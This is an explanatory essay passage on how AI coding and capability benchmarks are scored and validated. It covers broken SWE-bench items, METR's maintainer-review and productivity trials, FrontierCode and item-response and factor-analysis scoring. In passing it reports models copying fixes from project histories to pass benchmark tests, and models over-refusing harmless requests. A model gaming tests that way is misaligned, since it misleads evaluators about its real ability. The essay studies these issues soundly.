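OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public items had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 items for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

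A model that scored 80.3% on a test with 30% of its items broken must have passed about a third of the broken items, even if it solved every sound one. Some broken items were too easy because their tests barely checked the requested feature and accepted incomplete work. Models may also have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

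These are faults under almost any definition of coding, because guessing that a function should be called `get_annotation`, or remembering another person's fix, doesn't make someone a good programmer. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, they are operational problems, which test builders could fix without agreeing on what coding is. But even perfect tests would barely measure whether the next programmer could understand the code, and people disagree about how much that matters.

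### Would the maintainers accept it?

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four software maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions. METR didn't tell them which changes came from an AI, and asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had prompted the agents to write any.

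Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR set a human baseline by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

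The adjustment assumes that whatever made maintainers reject good human work affected the AI's work to the same degree. That is hard to verify, particularly since the maintainers might have recognised some of the human changes from their own projects. The gap is large either way, but it ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so it isn't clear whether the higher standards are the project's or that reviewer's.

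The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: some didn't fix the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the last reason involves a different definition of coding. If a change passes the tests without fixing the problem, the tests have missed a failure that matters just as much to someone who cares only about working code. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic failures of this sort. The 24-point gap therefore comes partly from bad measurement and partly from a real difference in what people want.

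The choice of measure may also change which model looks better. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
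| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and joint last by the maintainers' decisions. METR found its code quality much weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The individual figures are uncertain because METR had to extrapolate beyond SWE-bench Verified's narrow range of task lengths, so a difference of two minutes means very little. Still, this comparison is closer to a direct test of whether definitions change rankings than anything available for reasoning, because the models and their changes were the same and only the standard for success differed.

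The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR does not claim that the agents lacked the ability to write acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could probably solve many of the problems. The success rate on the first attempt is useful to a project deciding whether to let agents submit work unsupervised, but it is too low an estimate for a programmer who will read the code and reply with comments.

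The agents in the study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the models of late 2026. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant among models that were the best of their time. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said on X that capabilities are growing fast enough to close even large gaps quickly, The Decoder reports.

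### What happens to real pull requests

It is also possible to measure, without an experiment, how often projects merge the changes that agents submit. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents submitted on GitHub and found that 71.5% were merged. The rate depended on the type of work. It was 84% for documentation but only 38% for new features by GitHub's Copilot agent.

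These figures aren't comparable with METR's, though they look much better, because people choose which jobs to give an agent and can ask it to revise. Projects also turn down changes for reasons unrelated to quality. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read through 717 agent-written pull requests. Of the 353 rejected ones, 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, 31.2% were duplicates, abandoned or overtaken by other work, and 33.1% had no visible explanation. Of the merged ones, 15.4% had needed a reviewer's feedback or corrections.

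Counting only clear agent failures, rather than all rejections, changes the comparison between agents. In the full set of 9,799 pull requests from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample, projects rejected 46% of those by the agent Devin and 29% of those by OpenAI's Codex. But clear agent failures made up 24% of the rejected Devin pull requests in the sample, and 48% of the rejected Codex ones. If the sample is representative, about 11% of all Devin's pull requests were clear failures (0.46 × 0.24), compared with 14% of Codex's (0.29 × 0.48). Many rejections were unexplained, so this doesn't show that Devin was better, but it does make merge rates poor evidence that Codex was.

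A real outcome isn't necessarily a better measure than a test. Merge rates come from real conditions, but they also reflect how busy a project is and who else is working on the same problem. METR's maintainers judged the code itself, though under artificial conditions.

### Turning a maintainer's judgment into a score

Asking maintainers to review every change by every new model would be slow and expensive, so Cognition, the company that makes Devin, had maintainers write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each.

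Each task has a list of criteria, which cover whether the change works, breaks anything, passes the project's automatic style checks, touches only what it needs to, and is readable and well designed, and whether the agent's own tests are good. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that it meets.

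Several of the grading methods address faults in the older benchmarks. Some tests pass only if the code uses a particular function name, so a language model adapts them to the names the agent chose. A program checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original code, where they should fail because the problem is still there. Another language model judges qualities such as readability.

One task shows how this definition differs from passing tests. It asks the agent to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The output was identical to the approved solution's, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero.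 That score would seem absurd to someone who needs a script to run once, but perhaps not to someone who expects to maintain the program for ten years.

FrontierCode also makes it harder to distinguish faulty items from demanding ones. OpenAI counts an item as broken if its tests enforce requirements that nobody could reasonably infer from the prompt. Cognition deliberately leaves requirements unstated because it thinks a good programmer should work them out. One criterion for thoroughness in its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is that an agent should fix every instance of a bug when the prompt mentions only one. The two companies may well agree on most cases, since OpenAI also accepts ambiguities that a programmer could resolve by studying the surrounding code. But what a programmer "could reasonably infer" depends partly on what the job is understood to include, which can't be settled by better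 quality control.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score in June 2026 on the first version's 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. Version 2.0, released in October, has larger tasks and more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Both also led on version 1.1, but SWE-2 fell from third on that version to sixth on 2.0 among the eight models Cognition compared. It is hard to tell from these scores whether the gap METR found has closed, because the tasks are different and much harder. The scores do suggest that the best models still often miss what these maintainers consider essential, at least on difficult work and without feedback.

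One reason for caution is that Cognition sells a coding agent and built the benchmark that it says gives the most accurate ranking. It keeps the tasks private, which protects them from leaking but also prevents outsiders from checking them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Another reason is that METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of changes that their own projects had already merged. If maintainers disagree that much, a list of criteria written by one of them partly measures that person's taste, and a skilled human newcomer might also score well below 100%.

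### The parts of the job that benchmarks leave out

FrontierCode uses a broader definition of good code than SWE-bench, but both mostly test whether an agent can change a program as requested. Programmers also work out what the customer wants, choose a design, review other people's code and keep old systems running. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this work current benchmarks cover. It looks at the nine coding benchmarks in the reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest leading models in October 2026.

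Only two of the nine benchmarks, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, came with an explicit statement of what they were meant to measure. FrontierSWE's introductory post had too little information to analyse. For the other six, Berndt and colleagues inferred a label from the tasks, such as "bug fixing capability" for SWE-bench Multimodal and "web development capability" for Vibe Code Bench.

The most common metric was the pass rate, reported by seven of the eight benchmarks that could be analysed. FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas also give scores based on lists of criteria. In Vibe Code Bench, an agent tries out each finished web application in a browser, and a sequence of actions counts as successful if at least 90% of its steps work.

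Berndt and colleagues argue that a benchmark like this can be evidence that an agent can implement something, but doesn't show that it can understand requirements, design a system, review code or maintain existing software. Calling the result "software engineering capability" would be construct underrepresentation, in the terms used for GSM8K. SWE-Atlas is one partial exception, with 124 questions about how existing code works, 90 tasks on writing tests and 70 on reorganising code without changing what it does. But a company would learn little from most of these scores about whether an agent could decide what to build.

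The researchers don't call any of the benchmarks invalid, and they describe their study as preliminary. One researcher assigned the labels with help from a language model, and the team did not systematically check what evidence supported each benchmark's validity.

The three companies' reports are also hard to compare because each company chooses its own benchmarks. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench appear in all three reports, and five of the nine benchmarks appear in just one. Anthropic's report for Opus 5.5 still includes SWE-bench Pro, two months after OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark. Of the seven benchmarks with enough public data to check, only two include a difficulty rating for each task, so it is hard to tell whether a model with a higher score solved harder problems or just more of the easy ones.

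### Do programmers finish sooner?

Measuring how long people take avoids some of these gaps, because it includes the time they spend working out what to ask for, waiting for the agent and repairing its mistakes. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers chose 246 tasks they needed to do anyway. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools, and the developers recorded how long it took.

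Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. Dubach (2026) notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

At the time, the leading models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. METR says its later finding about maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. If half of the code that passes the tests isn't good enough to merge, someone has to find and fix the problems, and an expert on the project may be faster writing the code from scratch.

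METR's trial is weaker evidence about other programmers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) contrasts it with a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Productivity rose by 26% on average in that trial, but most of the gain went to junior developers, and senior ones who knew their code well gained little or nothing. Both results could be right. The larger trial is more relevant to an employer with many new recruits, and METR's is more relevant to a maintainer of a mature project.

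METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. A negative number means that tasks took less time with AI:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
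| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals also include zero effect. METR considers the data unreliable anyway, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off.

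When developers keep some tasks out of a trial, the results can greatly understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has six equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the others. Across all six, AI saves 25% of the time. If the developer leaves out two of the three tasks that AI would speed up, the saving on the remaining four is only 12.5%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers in early 2026 were likely getting more out of AI than a year before, though it can't say how much more.

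A reanalysis fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample, but 12% for tasks where developers had predicted that AI would help substantially. Developers would be most reluctant to submit those tasks. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster, though the highest of 57 noisy estimates is probably partly luck.

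### Whose time, and doing what?

Even a perfect trial of this kind would not settle what counts as saving work, because programmers do different things when they have AI. In a 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR distinguished how much faster people work from how much more value they produce. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in far less time than it would take by hand, but the researcher would never have built it without AI, and it may have little value. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These are people's own estimates, and the first trial showed how wrong such estimates can be.

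Records of what the agents did depend less on memory, but they have a similar weakness. METR's analysis of coding transcripts (2026) estimated that seven of its staff completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true benefit because they cover only tasks that people chose to do with AI.

Writing code faster also shortens only one part of the job. Dubach puts writing code at 25–35% of software development. If the share is 30% and AI doubles coding speed, the whole project takes 15% less time. Agents can help with the other parts too, but the benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues examined give little indication of how well.

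Some of the work may move to somebody else. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. This wasn't an experiment, so other changes at these companies could be partly responsible. But a developer who finishes in half the time and leaves a colleague with an extra hour of checking hasn't necessarily saved the company anything. To find out, an employer would have to measure from the original request to working software, including reviewers' hours and later repairs.

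## How the choice of scoring model changes what a score means

Once people have agreed on the tasks and on what counts as success, they still need a rule for turning each AI model's right and wrong answers into a score. Most benchmarks report the share of right answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), two researchers at MIT, argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that even this simple rule assumes a theory of what it means to be capable.

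They compare several scoring models, which are statistical descriptions of how a test-taker's capability produces right and wrong answers. Psychologists and educational testers developed these models for testing people. An evaluator uses a scoring model to infer capability from the answers, so two models can give different results for the same answers.

### Average accuracy

Classical test theory, from the early 20th century, treats a test score as a true score plus an error:

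φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score and ε is the error. The theory assumes that errors average to zero and are unrelated to the true score. A student who took many equivalent versions of a test would sometimes be lucky and sometimes careless, and their average score would approach θ. In practice, evaluators average over the questions and count each one equally, as in nearly all AI benchmarks.

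The assumption about errors is reasonable for people, but AI models often make errors that depend on the wording of the question, the settings or the earlier conversation. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for wording:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

The small *i* stands for one question, xᵢ for its wording, and s(xᵢ) for how much that wording helps or hurts the model. If a benchmark words each question only one way, nobody can separate the last two influences from the capability. A model that scores 70% might have a true score of 70%, or a true score of 60% and wording that happens to suit it.

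Asking each question in many ways and averaging the results helps if the helpful and unhelpful wordings cancel out. Evaluators have to assume they do, because nobody can list all the natural ways to ask a question. Averaging is also a decision about what the capability includes. People who define reasoning by its robustness would count sensitivity to wording as a weakness in the model's reasoning, so they would want it reported separately.

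### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory gives each test-taker an unobserved ability and gives each question its own properties. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Discrimination determines how sharply the chance rises as ability increases. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0. If its discrimination is 2, a model with an ability of −1 has a 12% chance of getting it right and a model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance. If its discrimination is only 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the answer reveals much less about which model is better.

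In an invented example, two models answer the same four questions:

| Question | Difficulty (*b*) | Discrimination (*a*) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | Wrong | Right |

Both models have an accuracy of 50%. To estimate ability, the evaluator adds up the discriminations of the questions each model got right, which gives 4 for Model A and 1 for Model B. The best estimate of a model's ability is the value of θ at which the formula predicts that total. This is about 0.86 for Model A and −0.86 for Model B. Four questions are far too few for a reliable estimate, but models with equal accuracy can also get different ability estimates on a test with thousands of questions.

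The difference comes entirely from the unequal discriminations. If all four questions had a discrimination of 1, both models would have a total of 2 and therefore the same ability, even if the questions varied in difficulty. A model that got only the two hardest questions right would tie with a model that got only the two easiest right, because its failures on easy questions count against it as much as its successes on hard ones count in its favour. Difficulty does matter when models answer different questions, since getting half of a hard test right indicates more ability than getting half of an easy one right.

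In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this scoring model to eight safety benchmarks. Within every benchmark, the discriminations varied roughly tenfold, and statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that they were equal.

There is a good case for giving less weight to questions with low discrimination, because some of them have ambiguous wording or a wrong answer in the key, which makes a right answer weak evidence of ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that converting answers into ability estimates made benchmark results more valid.

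But a question can also have low discrimination because it tests a skill mostly unrelated to the rest of the test. Imagine a coding test with 95 questions on Python and five on an old language that a bank still uses. If skill in the old language doesn't correlate with skill in Python, those five questions will probably get low weights, although the bank cares about them most. Plain accuracy would give them 5% of the weight, which is also too little for the bank. Neither scoring model reflects the user's needs unless somebody builds them in.

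The weights also depend on which AI models supplied the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the AI models into two halves and fitted the scoring model to each half separately. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. The figure rose to 68% when they added assumptions that made extreme values less likely.

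A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats an AI agent's language model and its scaffold (the software that lets it search, use tools and recover from errors) as one test-taker. The estimated "ability" is therefore partly due to the scaffold.

### A list of skills

A single number is not much use to a teacher who wants to know what a pupil still has to learn. Cognitive diagnostic models represent capability as a list of skills that the test-taker has or hasn't mastered. Somebody has to write the list and decide which skills each question requires.

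Jo and Wilson give the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which needs addition and subtraction. A test-taker with both skills may still get it wrong through carelessness, and the slip rate, *s*, is the probability of this. Someone who lacks either skill may still get it right by luck or a shortcut, with a probability called the guess rate, *g*. The chance of a right answer is therefore 1 − *s* for a test-taker with both skills and *g* for anyone else.

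If the slip rate is 0.1 and the guess rate is 0.2, the results depend on whether the question needs both skills or either one:

| Skills mastered | Chance if both are needed | Chance if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Addition only | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Subtraction only | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first rule suits 3 + 4 − 1, while the second suits a problem that people can solve by more than one method, such as algebra or trial and error. Under either rule, the question 3 + 4 − 1 alone can't distinguish a model that can only add from one that can only subtract. A test meant to report on both skills also needs questions that use just one of them.

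The report is easy to understand, but its accuracy depends on the list of skills. If some questions also need a skill that isn't listed, such as reading a table, the evaluator will blame failures on the listed skills.

Bayesian network skill models add connections between the skills. Designers of tutoring software use them to represent, for example, that multiplying large numbers depends on being able to add. When a pupil gets several long multiplications right, the software raises its estimate of the probability that the pupil can add, even if it asked no addition questions. This gets more information from each answer but requires further assumptions about how skills depend on one another. Those assumptions could easily be wrong for a language model, which might be good at something without having the skills a person would need to learn first.

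### The same answers under four scoring models

Jo and Wilson tried all four scoring models on seven open language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used four simple word tasks, such as choosing a word that rhymes, and four harder tasks: judging causes, recommending films, spotting invalid arguments and detecting sarcasm. They asked each question in 20 ways.

Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points, and the direction varied. On the rhyming task, the original wording lowered accuracy for one Llama model but raised it for a Qwen model and a Gemma model. On the task about causes, smaller Qwen and Gemma models beat larger ones from the same families on the original wording, but the larger ones did better on the rewordings.

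Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models the same way, but the ability estimates from item response theory separated some models that accuracy couldn't, and needed fewer questions to do so. They also changed the comparison between tasks. One Qwen model was equally accurate at detecting sarcasm and at deciding whether words belonged to a category, but its estimated ability was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier.

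The two skill-based scoring models also mostly agreed, except about social reasoning. The AI models being tested did badly at recommending films, which the diagnostic model could explain only by poor social reasoning. The Bayesian network included another skill, world knowledge, which affected the tasks on films and causes as well as social reasoning itself. Because the AI models had done better at detecting sarcasm, which also draws on social reasoning, the network attributed more of the film errors to weak world knowledge and gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning.

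A simplified calculation with the same slip and guess rates as before illustrates why. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has social reasoning, and it then gets a film question wrong. If the question needs only social reasoning, the probability that the model has it falls to 11%:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11

Now suppose the question also needs world knowledge, which the model independently has a 50% chance of having. A model with social reasoning would get the question wrong 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8), because it may not know the films. The same wrong answer then lowers the probability that it has social reasoning only to 36%:

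(0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.36

Both calculations use the same answer, but a company choosing a model to talk to customers might reject the model based on the first estimate and keep testing it based on the second.

The experiment can't show which estimate of social reasoning is right, and Jo and Wilson don't claim that it does. They chose the skills themselves, as a demonstration. Researchers could test the estimates by putting the relevant facts about each film in the question. If the models then did much better, a lack of world knowledge was probably the problem.

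The language models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Jo and Wilson also tested the effect of wording on two larger language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and found smaller but still noticeable effects. They didn't apply the four scoring models to these two, so it isn't clear how often the choice of scoring model would matter for the leading language models of late 2026. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators would state and justify these choices.

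### Can the data settle how many capabilities there are?

Evaluators' lists of skills can be disputed, so researchers might try to derive the skills from test scores instead. They can use factor analysis to look for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that explain why some scores rise and fall together across models. If models that are good at algebra also tend to be good at geometry, but not at poetry, the analysis might produce one factor for mathematics and another for poetry.

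*BenchMIRT*, released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in September 2026, applies this idea to individual questions. It uses a version of item response theory with more than one ability. With two, the chance of a right answer depends on a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b, so each question has a separate discrimination for each ability. Ai2 analyzed results from 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. Repeating it gave the same two.

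Most benchmarks matched their labels, but BBQ, the benchmark for social bias, was much more closely related to reasoning than to safety. This agrees with what Desai and colleagues found by comparing rankings. WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge of subjects such as biology and computer security, was also related mainly to reasoning, but models that reasoned better got lower scores. WMDP counts a failure to provide dangerous knowledge as the safe result, so a model can look safe just because it doesn't know much.

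These are useful findings about particular tests, but they don't establish that language models have two capabilities. Ai2 chose six benchmarks about reasoning and ten about safety, and a different selection could produce different dimensions.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a different selection, with only safety benchmarks. In their analysis, a single factor fitted poorly and explained 47% of the differences between models, while three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that were strict about refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones that looked suspicious, so an average "safety" score would combine results that tend to move in opposite directions. Safety can therefore look like several dimensions when researchers analyze it alone, even if it looks like one alongside a set of reasoning tests.

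Even the choice of three factors was uncertain. One standard method for deciding how many to keep gave three, and a variant gave two. The factors' names are also debatable. The contextual harm factor came from AdvBench and a benchmark of health questions, the only two of the eight benchmarks that a program graded by looking for particular strings of text, so it may partly reflect the grading method. The truthfulness factor included Do-Not-Answer, which is supposed to test whether models refuse harmful requests.

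### Is the main factor just size?

Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so a factor that seems to represent general ability might only represent size. Similarly, if children aged five to fifteen took tests of reading, arithmetic and running, the older children would do better on all three. A single factor would explain most of the differences in their scores, even though running and arithmetic are different abilities.

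In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns argues that earlier studies made roughly this mistake. One of them, by Ilić and Gignac in 2024, reported an "Artificial General Ability" factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Kearns developed the structured capabilities model, which allows for measurement error and in which a language model's size influences its capabilities and its capabilities influence its scores.

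The structured capabilities model also replaces the usual straight-line relationship between capabilities and scores with an S-shaped curve. Scores can't go above 100%, and on multiple-choice questions they rarely fall far below what guessing would produce. Improving from 89% to 99% is therefore harder than improving from 50% to 60%. On the curve, the first improvement requires about six times as large an increase in capability as the second, ignoring the effect of guessing.

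Kearns used results from 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, the collection from which Jo and Wilson took their harder tasks. A standard factor model found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured capabilities model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by model size.

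His own results suggest that the dominant factor disappeared mostly because of the S-shaped curve, not because he included size. When he tested a version with the curve but no information about size, the three largest factors were already responsible for 41%, 37% and 14%. The three new factors all still correlated with size. Including size did improve the balance between the model's fit and its complexity. The structured capabilities model also made smaller errors on average than an existing method when predicting scores on a task it hadn't seen, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

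The number of large factors depended on whether the researcher fitted a straight line or a curve. Researchers have good reasons to prefer the curve, but those reasons come from how test scores behave, not from a theory of what capabilities language models have.

The three factors are also hard to interpret. The tasks most strongly associated with the largest factor included counting objects, understanding dates and recommending films. Kearns describes these as simple enumeration, simple parsing and detecting sentiment. Someone else could conclude that the tasks have nothing in common except that smaller models can do them.

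### Giving every model the same preparation

Models may also rank differently on two tests because their developers prepared them for different tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". Developers train a model on material relevant to a type of task, much as a school might spend extra time on the format of an exam. This isn't cheating, because they don't use the test questions themselves.

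Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this difference. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained separate copies of 61 language models on practice questions from that benchmark before testing them, which produced 1,464 trained models. They then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models similarly.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in the opposite order. The average rose from 0.52 without the extra training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered about 76% of model pairs the same way before the training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

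A single component explained 70% of the variation in scores before the training and 86% afterwards. This component rose with the computing power that developers had originally used to train the models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one underlying factor dominates a model's potential, and that much of the apparent variety in capabilities comes from unequal preparation.

Zhang and colleagues found that, for models that had not been trained to follow instructions, how well a model predicted ordinary text before the extra training was a good guide to its ranking afterwards. The differences that the benchmarks agreed on must therefore have existed, at least in part, before that training. This is some evidence that the training did not simply make the models more alike.

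But the 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. As with the children, a range this wide makes a general factor look more important than it would be among models of similar size. Buyers often choose between a few leading models, and smaller differences in particular skills could determine their choice.

The results also suggest a separate mathematical skill. Before the extra training, the two mathematics benchmarks agreed with each other no more than with benchmarks on other subjects. Afterwards, their agreement with each other was 0.84, while their average agreement with benchmarks on other subjects was between 0.66 and 0.77. This is only one pair of benchmarks, but it suggests that unequal preparation can hide a distinct capability as well as create the appearance of one.

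Training a model before testing it also changes what the score means. The score then estimates how well the model could do after further training, which is helpful to a company that plans to train a model on its own documents. A company that will use the model as it comes needs to know how well it does without that training. Both are capabilities in the sense of what a model can do under stated conditions, but the conditions differ. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend both kinds of test. Their own test, which trains the model first, is hard to apply to many commercial models because their owners don't make it easy for outsiders to train them.

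Giving every model the same training before the test could improve developers' incentives, though. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a mathematical study of competition between developers, proves that current benchmarks lead to no stable set of strategies, because some developer can always gain by changing how it prepares its model. Under certain conditions, giving all models the same training leads to one stable outcome, in which the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality. Someone would still have to decide which tasks quality should cover.

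### What a factor can reveal about a capability

Factors are good evidence about whether tests belong together, as with BBQ and the reasoning benchmarks. But researchers have to name the factors themselves, and several descriptions often fit the same results equally well. Suppose two factors explain a set of scores. One researcher might call them verbal and mathematical ability, while another might use overall ability and the difference between mathematical and verbal ability. Both descriptions fit the data equally well because anyone who knows one pair of numbers can calculate the other. In Ai2's analysis, even the direction of a dimension could vary between runs, and in one case a lower number meant a model was safer.

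A factor also doesn't have to correspond to anything inside a model. Borsboom and colleagues' causal account requires an attribute that produces the differences in scores, but a factor might only summarise the effects of model size, training data and grading methods. An experiment, such as training models on one skill at a time, would be better evidence of a cause.

Factor analysis also can't detect a capability that every model has to the same degree, because it works only from differences between models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed questions on which all the models got the same result, because those questions couldn't help tell the models apart. That is sensible for comparing models, but an airline that needs a chatbot to understand dates correctly still needs that ability when every model on the market has it. The airline would want those questions back in the test, in case the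 next version gets them wrong.

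## Tools that let practitioners choose test items for their own definition

An airline that needs a chatbot to handle dates correctly may find suitable test items scattered across existing benchmarks whose names don't mention dates. Several research groups have built tools for finding such items. The groups pool items from many benchmarks and record how various models did on each one. The user describes a capability in ordinary words, such as "working out dates across time zones", and the tool retrieves the matching items. The user can then rank models on those items alone.

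In principle, these tools let people with different definitions of a capability share one pool of test items. A bank can search for items in the old programming language it still depends on, while a start-up can search for items in Python. This works only if the search finds the right items and the pool contains enough of them to rank models reliably.

### Combining results from different benchmarks

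*ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) describes an early tool of this kind. In its example, a biochemist who wants a model to help design antibody experiments types in "immunology" or "antibodies" and gets a ranking of models for that subject. The test items for language models came from two large benchmark collections, HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers. A second version covers models that handle images as well as text.

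ONEBench searches for test items in two ways. Semantic search converts the query and every item into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then picks the items whose embeddings are closest to the query's, so a search for "immunology" can find a question about vaccines that doesn't contain that word. Metadata search filters items by recorded labels, such as subject or question type.

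The retrieved items are hard to combine into one result because benchmarks score answers differently and few models have attempted every item. One benchmark marks answers right or wrong, another gives partial credit, and a third records which of two answers a person preferred. Ghosh and colleagues convert the results on each item into a ranking of the models that attempted it, then combine the rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, a standard statistical model of rankings.

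The Plackett–Luce model gives each AI model a strength, γ. The chance that an AI model comes first on an item is its strength divided by the total strength of all the models that attempted it. The same rule then applies to second place among those that remain, and so on. For three models, the probability of the order A, B, C is

P(A, B, C) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B + γ_C) × γ_B / (γ_B + γ_C)

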